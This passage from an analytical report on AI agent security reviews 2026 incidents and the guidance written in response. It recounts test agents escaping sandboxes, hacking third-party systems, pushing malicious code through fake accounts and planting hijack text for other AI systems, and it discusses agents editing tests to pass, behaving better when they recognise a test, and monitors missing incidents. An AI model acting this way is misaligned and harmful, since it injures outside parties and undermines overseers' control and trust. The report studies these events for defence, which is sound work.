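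Guidance on insider threats comes closer to covering harmful actions that nobody asked for, because it assumes that people with valid access may do harm. For that reason, SP 800-53 includes background checks to screen people out and formal sanctions to deter them. Neither control suits an agent, because it has no personal history to check and can't be deterred by the threat of losing a job.

The catalog covers human error and natural disasters as well as hostile attacks, and its guidance on accidents applies regardless of motive. But a safeguard designed for accidents may not stop an agent, which may find a way around it while pursuing a goal. Suppose the company blocks the release of any version that hasn't passed the tests. That is enough to stop a careless employee, but a coding agent that can't get its fix to pass might edit the test instead, and the block would then let the release through.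 The company has to protect the tests too, as it would against a dishonest employee.

Specialists knew that agents could fail without an attacker. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, separates unintentional AI incidents, such as unauthorized decisions, from intentional ones, such as backdoors. It made the same distinction in a 2021 white paper. Google's slides on crisis response list an agent executing the wrong action separately from prompt injection. OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency applies regardless of why the model malfunctions.

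Advice on how to respond to such failures was slower to arrive. Japan's AI safety institute objects that frameworks such as SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response, don't adequately address "uncontrollable abnormal behavior". It expects that a company that can't tell how far the problem extends may shut down much more than necessary. NIST lists an update of SP 800-61 as future work, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its bulletin about a May workshop. Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week*, a column for privacy professionals, that few organizations have updated their response plans for AI incidents.

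### Agents that left their test environments

The best-documented cases of agents taking actions nobody asked for happened during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, an operator switches off the safeguards that would block hacking in a released product, then asks an agent to break into a simulated network.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the models then accessed the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

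The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, and on July 30 it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue*, the review covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents.

The review had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth incident in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR. In that incident, which took place in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed third-party systems. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.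 It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

In all four, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, concludes that no model had decided to break out. Even so, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and an internal research model attacked third-party systems.

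The setup error doesn't fully explain these incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes them to a failure of operational security but also to two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI's case is more worrying in one respect, because its operators had set up a working barrier and the models got past it.

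Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes that Google and Meta have reported similar incidents. According to Johnson, many researchers at the AI companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer, which is a guess about what monitoring missed. Anthropic's wide search gives little support for the idea that so many incidents were as severe as its own four, but no other company has described a search on that scale.

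### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. It had given agents a hacking challenge in which they were supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Unlike the companies, it had connected the agents to the internet on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this was standard for the institute's cyber tests at the time.

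On July 28 the institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that agents had acted against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 in which the institute tested it, compared with one of the remaining 79.

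The worst case was an attack on a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. In other runs or at other stages, agents tried to get outsiders to run malicious code and planted text meant to hijack other AI systems. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and some of them found its messages and used what it had left behind.

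According to Muncaster, the institute named several contributing factors. Nobody had specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or not to deceive people. The monitoring wasn't designed to follow a run in real time. The challenge was close to impossible, which may have pushed the agents toward more unusual methods.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model had simply taken everything for part of the exercise. They rebuilt the situation in a simulation and studied the model's actions and written reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.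 A belief that the targets were fake is therefore at most a partial excuse, and the researchers advise evaluators to count such behavior as evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognizing that they are in a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test may behave worse in real use. UK AISI takes the cautious view that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

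### Two definitions of an incident

Whether an organization must record, report or investigate one of these events depends partly on how it defines an incident. The US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, discussed earlier, covers events that endanger information or an information system "without lawful authority", events that violate the law or a security or acceptable-use policy, and imminent threats of either.

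In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA introduced a separate term, "SI control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It refers to an incident in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. These limits can be policies, controls or security measures, and they may be explicit or implicit. The incident counts even if it affects no outside party.

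According to the agencies, the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, while a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. The table applies the two definitions to several cases.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | SI control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's bug report gets the coding agent to post the credential | Yes | No, because an attacker directed the action |
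| A criminal orders an agent to break into a company | Yes | No, because the agent's operator directed the action |
| OpenAI's models leave a test environment and enter Hugging Face's systems | Yes | Yes |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database during a freeze | Arguable, since the agent had valid access; a freeze that counts as a security policy would settle it | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment that its owner never approved | Only if the payment endangers a system or information, or breaks a law or a relevant policy | Yes |

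The older definition excludes harm an agent does with valid access, unless it breaks a law or a policy. The definition also fits badly with harm outside computing. The agencies' examples of control incidents include making unauthorized payments, contacting outsiders and moving machinery.

The new definition excludes everything an attacker caused. Under a footnote, actions that result from a malicious prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor count as instructed and are not the primary cause of a control incident. The definition also excludes minor breaches. The agencies call an event a near-miss if nothing went wrong but an incident was reasonably foreseeable or imminent. The older definition has no separate category for near-misses, since an imminent threat is enough to make an event an incident.

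The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply to some incidents. In Anthropic's four incidents, the operator had asked Claude to attack something, although the targets were supposed to be simulated. The agencies probably meant to include such cases, because their examples mention exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. But an agent that attacks the exact address its operator mistakenly supplied has arguably followed its instructions. The messages that one agent left for others in the British test are even harder to classify. The agent that wrote them acted without instruction, but the agents that used them were following another agent's suggestions, and the definition leaves unclear whether a stray agent is an "adversarial source".

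Investigators also need to know the cause before they can apply the definition. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warns that malicious activity is hard to tell from unexpected outcomes. If the coding agent's credential appears in a public comment, the company should revoke it immediately whatever the cause, but may need days to establish whether a stranger's text was responsible.

For that reason, the new category is more useful for prevention and statistics than for the first response. Counting injections and uninstructed actions separately lets a company see which problem is growing. A company with many injections should look at what its agents read, while one with many uninstructed actions should look at its choice of model and the limits it enforces.

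### The ten key practices of October 2026

The same document lists ten voluntary practices in five stages. Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where companies test AI models. The agencies link many items to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. In the table below, the middle column gives roughly equivalent controls from SP 800-53, and the last column describes what agents change.

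| Practice | Familiar counterpart | What agents change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and implement technical controls | Least privilege (AC-6), boundary protection (SC-7) | The agent itself may look for gaps in the controls |
| 2. Build organizational and personnel readiness | Incident response testing (IR-3) | Staff must rehearse for an incident with no intruder |
| 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | System monitoring (SI-4) | Harmful actions come from a trusted account |
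| 4. Validate and secure monitors | Protection of audit information (AU-9) | The monitor is often another AI model, with faults of its own |
| 5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence | Retention of audit records (AU-11) | The agent's own account may be false, as Lemkin found |
| 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Incident handling (IR-4) | Accounts and files that the agent created outside may remain |
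| 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | System recovery (CP-10) | Restoring the system doesn't change the model's behavior |
| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Coordination with suppliers (IR-6(3)) | The victim may have no connection with the operator |
| 9. Notify government | Incident reporting (IR-6) | An incident may involve no breach of an information system |
| 10. Share information publicly | Threat awareness and information sharing (PM-16) | Other companies' models may have the same fault |

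Most of this is established practice, as people who want to extend existing guidance would expect. NIST, NSA and CISA tie nine of the ten items in Practice 1 to earlier guidance. The agencies tell organizations to limit the agent's access, let it reach only approved network addresses if possible, and be able to stop it quickly.

The one item without such a link advises operators to tell agents clearly what the task covers and what is off limits. This addresses a real omission in the British test, where the agents had no specific ban on using the internet or deceiving people. Lemkin gave clear instructions and still lost his database, but a written limit at least makes a breach easy to recognize.

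Some items are new in substance even though they cite older guidance. The clearest example is item 1.8, under which organizations should design their security "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Security teams never have time to fix every flaw, so they usually start with the ones outsiders can reach and leave flaws deep inside an isolated network for later. That order makes less sense when an agent works inside the network every day.

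Suppose the company removes the deployment credential from the coding agent session that reads bug reports but forgets a copy in an old backup folder. A stranger would have to get the agent to look there, but an agent trying to finish a release might search the folders by itself and find the copy. Under item 1.8, the company would assume this will happen and search for stray copies before the agent does.

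Under item 1.4, operators should restrict the ways an agent can persist after its task or communicate without permission, especially any channel through which someone or something could copy the model or run it unmonitored. Item 1.2 recommends single-use infrastructure and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. In the British test, these measures could have kept agents from reusing what another had left behind, but only if the measures also covered public websites.

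Under item 1.9, organizations should test their safeguards with both people and AI systems, but use AI systems only where an action beyond the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. The restriction is sensible, since several of the summer's incidents began as tests.

People can't do all of the monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain their models in tests because there is so much data, Johnson reports. Reading each of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in Anthropic's search for one minute would take one person about 77 years of full-time work (153,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year). But AI review can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, which relied on an AI agent, overlooked the January incident, so practice 4, on validating the monitors, matters.

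According to Johnson, the agencies also want companies to use independent auditors and involve executives personally in decisions to pause or restart a project. Critics have complained that Anthropic and OpenAI depend on a few small research organizations for outside testing, when they could hire established security firms.

The practices would have helped with some of the summer's incidents more than others. A strict list of approved addresses, enforced at a monitored gateway, would probably have prevented the British incident and the four at Anthropic. It might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which got out through an unknown flaw. Live monitoring and a quick shutdown would have mattered more in that case.

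The document has a narrow audience. Hale (2026) points out in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that it concerns agents on long tasks with little supervision, especially unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. It is written mainly for organizations that train or evaluate such agents, though the agencies add that it "may also apply" to those that deploy them. Nobody has told companies with ordinary coding agents to use practice 1, although they could adopt it almost unchanged.

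### What outside victims get

Several of the summer's victims had no part in the tests that harmed them. In December, Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the playbook leaves such victims "dangerously exposed".

The agencies' Practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties, and item 2.3 has organizations set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents and supply information. The agencies also acknowledge that an agent can cause a cybersecurity incident at another organization, which can then follow ordinary guidance on intrusions.

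The criticism is still a strong one, because a reporting channel helps only those who know whom to contact, and an intrusion by a test agent looks much like any other. Opus 4.6 accessed an organization's systems in January, but Anthropic didn't find the incident until August, so it could not have told the organization before then. Anthropic says it has since notified all affected parties. But the practices are voluntary, so a victim can't require a developer to follow them.

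A company could report an incident promptly to a regulator and still leave the victim to find the damage. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting, a one-way notice from industry to an authority after the event, from incident response, which involves affected parties while the problem is going on. In its November bulletin, NIST plans to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, a list that leaves out bystanders.

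### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

Binding law could give victims more, but it may not apply to these tests. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, an October 2026 article in The Next Web, reports that some lawyers argue the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The argument is that lawmakers wrote the exemption to regulate products without burdening laboratories, and that they would want companies to test a model's dangerous abilities before release.

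However, the exemption ends when the model reaches the market, so it offers little protection for tests of a model that customers are already using. It also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". An accidental connection to the internet hardly fits the act's definition of such testing, which is a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Still, one could argue that a test agent on the open internet is in real-world conditions, whatever its operator intended.

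Article 55 offers a stronger argument for the act's reach. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Requiring this while exempting all development from scrutiny would be odd. But the companies' lawyers can answer that Article 55 binds a provider only once it has a model on the market, and that it does not yet cover an unreleased model.

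The European Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. The British institute's test raises a separate difficulty, because a government body outside the EU ran it and Anthropic only supplied the model.

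## What current guidance for agents covers

Besides the October 2026 practices, a company that uses a coding agent can draw on three main documents: OWASP's list of ten risks for agents, MITRE's ATLAS catalog of attacks, and the guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies. Together they address most of the failures that older guidance missed, but they don't always offer a safeguard that would have worked.

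### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP's contributors wrote the ten entries in response to incidents and demonstrations. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the work, hundreds of people took part. OWASP circulated an early public draft, which drew thousands of comments. National cybersecurity agencies, standards bodies, vendors and researchers reviewed the draft, as did a board of experts from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and Oracle, among others.

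The table applies each entry to the coding agent and gives the incident, if any, that OWASP named for it at the launch.

| Entry | What could happen with the coding agent | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | A bug report gets the agent to look for secrets instead of a bug | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses its comment tool to post a private file | Amazon Q |
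| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent uses a credential that its current task doesn't need | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The operator of an approved remote tool changes how it works | GitHub tool |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs a "test command" from a stranger's report | Auto-GPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | A false note about release settings misleads later sessions | Gemini |
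| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A forged message from a reviewing agent approves a release | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One agent's wrong diagnosis leads other agents to break more packages | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident summary persuades a maintainer to approve a harmful fix | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent edits a failing test so that it can publish | Replit |

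Of the six incidents named, only the Replit case clearly harmed a user. Most of the others were flaws or attacks that researchers demonstrated.

The entries overlap considerably. The poisoned bug report attack involves goal hijacking (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02) and exploitation of excessive access (ASI03). This overlap gives a team checking its design three chances to notice the problem. But it also makes the list a poor basis for statistics, since two analysts could easily file the same attack under different entries.

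The ten entries are also only a small part of OWASP's writing on agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a suite of five documents that includes a longer list of threats, a guide to threat modeling and detailed safeguards. The safeguards for agent memory fill one of the largest gaps in the older guidance. Developers should check whatever an agent saves, record where it came from, keep sessions separate and be able to roll the memory back. Separating sessions and rolling back are the more dependable measures, because a false note saved to memory is still valid text and may pass the check.

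OWASP recommends a checkpoint that examines each tool call before it runs and enforces least privilege. It also recommends digital signatures and fixed formats for messages between agents. A signature proves which agent sent a message, which would stop the forgery in the table. Signatures would not have stopped the attack on ServiceNow, because both agents were genuine and one was following a stranger's instructions.

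### Agents in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage. The catalog's data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), lists 16 tactics. Stealing the deployment credential would involve at least three: initial access through the bug report, credential access when the agent opens the configuration file, and exfiltration through the public comment. Under "lateral movement", a recent addition, MITRE points out that agents can be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

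MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, to add the first techniques specifically about agents to ATLAS, 14 in all including sub-techniques. That release had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A later count by EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. If the 170 includes sub-techniques, as seems likely, the number of attacks has grown by about half (from 112) and the number of mitigations by only about a third.

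MITRE labels techniques by the kind of system they apply to, such as predictive, generative or agentic AI, and by the strength of the evidence. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, while "realized" ones have appeared in real attacks. A team with little time could start with the realized techniques for agents. Some techniques with the agent label also apply to other systems. For example, downloading a public dataset or model to prepare an attack is labeled for predictive, generative and agentic AI.

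MITRE (2026) also used the catalog to analyze a real agent, OpenClaw. It matched attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques, mapped how the attacks unfold, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a chokepoint stops every attack that depends on it, just as removing one secret from the coding agent closes nine theft paths. Material for testing defenses is less advanced. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks with code for imitating attacks, but the first scenarios cover prompt injection against chatbots.

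ATLAS describes only what an adversary does, which is its main limitation. Nobody attacked Replit's agent before it deleted the database, so the incident doesn't fit any of its tactics. A company that relied only on ATLAS to identify dangers would miss actions an agent takes without instruction, whereas OWASP at least has an entry for rogue agents.

### The six-agency guide

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cover attacks and agents' own misbehavior together. They sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a scenario:

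- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. The purchasing agent described earlier is the example.
- Design and configuration risks come from how people set the system up. A customer-support agent checks permissions only at startup, so it keeps relying on an old approval after an attacker has taken over one of its components.
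- Behavior risks are about what the agent chooses to do. An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs.
- Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools. One agent invents an answer under heavy load, and other agents accept it as true.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace a decision. Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and their separate logs don't show which one made the mistake.

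The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is hard to reconcile with other parts of the guide. For high-stakes actions, they recommend requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. In their conclusion, they advise deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier tasks may follow.

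The milder version is more useful to the company with the coding agent. The company could let the agent propose fixes, which people can discard, but not let it publish. The agencies suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Publishing is hard to reverse, because users may install a harmful version before the company can withdraw it.

The agencies also warn that OWASP's list for language-model applications and ATLAS may not fully capture attacks unique to agents, because both focus on the vulnerabilities of language models. They still recommend OWASP's work and ATLAS as up-to-date sources for threat modeling. This doesn't contradict the warning, since an incomplete list can be a good place to start. But the warning was already somewhat dated for ATLAS, which had included agent techniques for months. The agencies mention OWASP's list for agents, the obvious way to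 fill this gap, only among further resources at the end.

The guide recommends more than 100 practices, grouped under design, development, deployment and operation, but doesn't rank them. They range from quick decisions, such as denying agents write access to their own logs, to substantial engineering projects, such as having an agent prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code. A small company can't do all of them, and the guide gives it little help in choosing.

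Some of the practices address failures that older guidance handled badly. For example, agents should not delegate tasks without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what. This is close to what ServiceNow needed, but the record would also need to show who wrote the text the first agent was following. The agencies also ask operators to monitor what agents store in memory and retrieve from it, but they set no rule for what an agent may save.

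Near the end, the agencies call traditional analysis of separate components "insufficient" and recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis and its security version. For investigating incidents, they recommend a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which looks for causes in the whole system, not just the part that failed. They present these methods as preparation for future risks, but a company could use them now to choose among the practices. For instance, it could start with the practices that help keep untested versions out of the registry and postpone many of the others.

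### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

With so many documents available, it would be useful to know how much each one covers. Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure this in March 2026, in a response to NIST's request for information. Their organization, Crew Scaler, was then applying for nonprofit status. They planned the work in four phases:

1. They assembled a technical description of modern agent systems, 86 chapters long.
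2. They had a generative AI model read it and propose threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. An expert reviewed these and revised or removed some.
3. They wrote a plan for searching the literature on each threat.
4. They began the searches, which were still under way when they published.

They then grouped the threats into 193 items in nine categories and scored 16 frameworks on every item. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means direct and specific mitigation. A framework's coverage score is the share of items on which it gets at least a 2.

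The table shows eight of the 16, with shares converted into numbers of items. ENISA is the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The toolkit comes from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). Two Amazon engineers wrote ATFAA/SHIELD, a threat model with matching defenses. The last two frameworks come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit.

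| Framework | Coverage score | Items covered | Items with direct mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agent documents | 65.3% | 126 | 28 |
| CDAO generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 120 | 9 |
| ATFAA/SHIELD | 62.2% | 120 | 6 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 102 | 19 |
| ENISA's AI framework | 50.8% | 98 | 2 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% | 94 | 10 |
| GAO accountability framework | 40.9% | 79 | 0 |
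| Defense Innovation Unit guidelines | 6.2% | 12 | 0 |

The last column is more informative than the coverage score. OWASP's documents cover 126 items, but they give direct and specific mitigation for only 28, or 14.5% of the full list. Their guidance on the other 98 is moderate or indirect. No other framework gives direct and specific mitigation for more items.

On average, the 16 frameworks are weakest on non-determinism (1.231), the tendency of agents to behave differently from one run to the next. Data leakage (1.340) and the exploitation of trust between agents (1.369) come next. The non-determinism result fits the difficulty with one-off assessments described earlier, because most frameworks assume a system that behaves the same way every time.

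Memory poisoning has the highest average (1.578), although earlier guidance said very little about agent memory. The category also includes poisoned training data, an older problem that many of the frameworks address. The 2023 guidelines from British, American and other agencies earned their only top score on that item.

### How far to trust the scores

General guidance is enough to earn a score of 2. Nguyen and colleagues say that ENISA's 2023 framework contains no guidance on prompt injection, trust between agents or securing human approvals, yet they count it as covering half of the list. The GAO framework dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and provides no specific technical controls. It still covers 79 items because general duties such as monitoring and human supervision count as moderate guidance. A developer who followed it would know that somebody has to supervise the coding agent, but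 not that bug reports are dangerous.

The threat list has weaknesses too. Nguyen and colleagues describe only one expert review, an initial one by a single person with an NVIDIA certification in agent systems. They also required the AI model to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for simpler AI systems. This was meant to avoid repetition, but a model told to find a difference will tend to produce one. One of the narrower threats is that attackers could hide slow operations from dashboards that leave out the slowest 1%. This is true of any monitored software, and the stated difference is that groups of agents hide them "even more thoroughly".

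The same requirement puts NIST at a disadvantage, because it was meant to exclude findings that NIST's publications had already addressed, and Nguyen and colleagues then scored those publications against the remaining findings. But the scoring also favors NIST in one way, because the entry for its AI Risk Management Framework includes its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, which contains most of the specific advice. The framework alone would presumably score below 48.7%.

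Every item counts equally, which distorts the totals. Prompt injection and related attacks make up only seven of the 193 items, while non-determinism, data leakage and trust exploitation have 34 each. A framework could omit injection and lose less than four percentage points, although most of the attacks on agents described earlier begin with it. The items also differ greatly in breadth. A single item on injection through tools and plugins covers at least nine narrower threats, including poisoned tool descriptions, so a score of 2 doesn't show which of them a framework addresses.

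The ranking of ATLAS is out of date. Nguyen and colleagues scored its spring 2025 release, which came out before MITRE added the first techniques for agents, but they scored the current version of OWASP's list for agents. The gap between 65.3% and 52.8% partly reflects the difference in age between the two documents.

The abstract also seems to contradict the results, since it states that no framework "achieves majority coverage of any single category". This can't be true if coverage means the same thing there as in the 65.3% figure. The overall share is a weighted average of the shares in the nine categories, so OWASP's documents must cover at least 65.3% of the items in at least one category.

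The abstract also calls an average score of 2 the expected minimum, but using that threshold doesn't help, because at least one framework averages 2.00 or more in six of the nine categories. For example, OWASP's documents average 2.16 on identity and provenance, and ATLAS averages 2.09 on trust exploitation.

The claim in the abstract most likely comes from the caption of a chart that averages scores across all 16 frameworks. No category in the chart reaches 1.6, the level at which Nguyen and colleagues consider most frameworks to give meaningful coverage. The chart therefore shows that the typical framework is weak in every category, not that every framework is. The 1.6 threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, because a category with half its scores at 2 and half at 1 would average 1.5. The claim might still hold if "coverage" means direct and specific mitigation, but the published averages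 aren't enough to tell.

Documents written for agents score higher than general ones, and specific safeguards are much rarer than general advice. These broad conclusions are the safest. Small differences in rank mean little, since a second scorer could easily reverse the four-item lead that ENISA's framework has over NIST's.

### Dangers that the list omits

Even a perfect score would mean only that a framework addresses the 193 listed items. If agents faced another 100 dangers missing from the list, OWASP's documents would cover between 43% of the total (126 of 293) and 77% (226 of 293), depending on how many of the extra dangers they address. The lower end is more likely, because people who write frameworks and people who write threat lists read the same papers and study the same incidents, so they tend to miss the same things.

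A threat list from 2023 would probably have left out instructions hidden in tool descriptions, since the main guidance documents of that year did. A framework could have covered every item on such a list and still left its users open to this attack.

Nguyen and colleagues' categories have a similar gap, since none of the nine covers an agent that knowingly breaks its limits, as several did in the summer of 2026. All 16 frameworks got the minimum score on five items, but these results are less alarming than they sound. Three of the items concern two specialized planning methods that a simple agent loop doesn't use, and another is a catch-all for "other" trust risks, which no framework could address specifically.

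*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) includes a taxonomy that records the kinds of agent system in which researchers have tested each attack. It comes with a warning that an attack may still be possible in kinds of system where no test is recorded.

### Other comparisons

Other assessments disagree with Nguyen and colleagues, sometimes sharply. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) rated existing frameworks on seven dimensions. On "multi-agent/tools", they gave ATLAS a "No" and OWASP a "Partial". Nguyen and colleagues ranked ATLAS first of 16 frameworks on trust exploitation in multi-agent systems, even though they used a release that lacked the techniques for agents. The Cisco team gave its own framework a "Yes" on all seven dimensions, so its table is best read as a statement of what Cisco set out to include. Still,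 the disagreement over ATLAS suggests that the ratings depend heavily on what each team counts as coverage.

Chu compared attacks with defenses in the research literature. This is a different question from what guidance covers, but it is relevant because a framework can do little more than name a danger that has no defense. Of the 28 cells in the survey's grid of system parts and attack speeds, seven have no published defense, and three of those seven contain documented attacks. The true gap is probably smaller, because the survey included only 18 papers on defenses and companies may have defenses that they haven't published.

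*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares a suite of test attacks called ACE with 25 OWASP threat categories, ten from its list for language models and 15 from its longer list for agents. ACE represents 11 of them and partly covers three. A category counts as represented if ACE includes at least one attack of that type, even if OWASP describes other variants. The remaining 11 include threats to training, document retrieval and identity systems, several of which the suite can't detect because it monitors activity in the computer's operating system. A company whose agent passed every ACE test would have no test results for nearly half of OWASP's categories.

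## Whether checklists and threat modeling reduce successful attacks

Guidance that covers more threats helps only if the organizations that follow it suffer fewer successful attacks. For AI agents, almost all the evidence on this comes from laboratory tests and competitions. Conventional security has a few field studies of organizations, which give a rough idea of what checklists and threat modeling can each achieve.

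### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organizations against a short list of controls in five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection, and software updates. Every applicant answers the same questionnaire, which an assessor then checks, so the scheme is close to a pure checklist.

According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), organizations with a Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without one. The cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited this figure in a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, and said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

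The lower rate of insurance claims among certified organizations doesn't prove that certification prevents attacks, because organizations choose whether to apply. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 organizations held a certificate, out of more than 5 million that were eligible. The 0.6% who volunteered were probably already more careful than the rest. Another problem is that the data comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. Some certified firms may forget they have this cover and never claim, while firms that buy insurance separately may do so because they expect trouble. Both effects would lower certified firms' claims relative to other firms' without preventing any attacks.

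Self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though. For the scheme to have had no effect, the firms that chose certification would have needed a claim rate 12.5 times lower than everyone else's before they applied (1 ÷ 0.08). If they would have made half as many claims anyway, the scheme would still have prevented 84% of the remainder (1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.5). The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites an earlier NCSC figure of 80% fewer claims, or 20 for every 100 in the comparison group, compared with 8 under the newer figure.

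The government also published an independent evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). The survey results that CyberSmart quotes from it are about perceptions. For instance, 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. The scheme is meant for such attacks, according to the UK government's summary of the evaluation, *Cyber Essentials scheme*. Of the scheme's five areas, only access control would do much about a poisoned bug report.

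### Security problems under full compliance

A checklist can prevent many common attacks and still leave serious weaknesses. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined what could go wrong in an organization that complied perfectly with US security standards. Six researchers audited every line of three standards, which protect federal tax records, payment card data and the electric grid.

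*Compliance Cautions* reports 148 security issues of varying severity. Experts at organizations that use the standards assessed 49 of them. The experts confirmed that 36 were present in their own systems and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. They rejected or could not confirm the other three.

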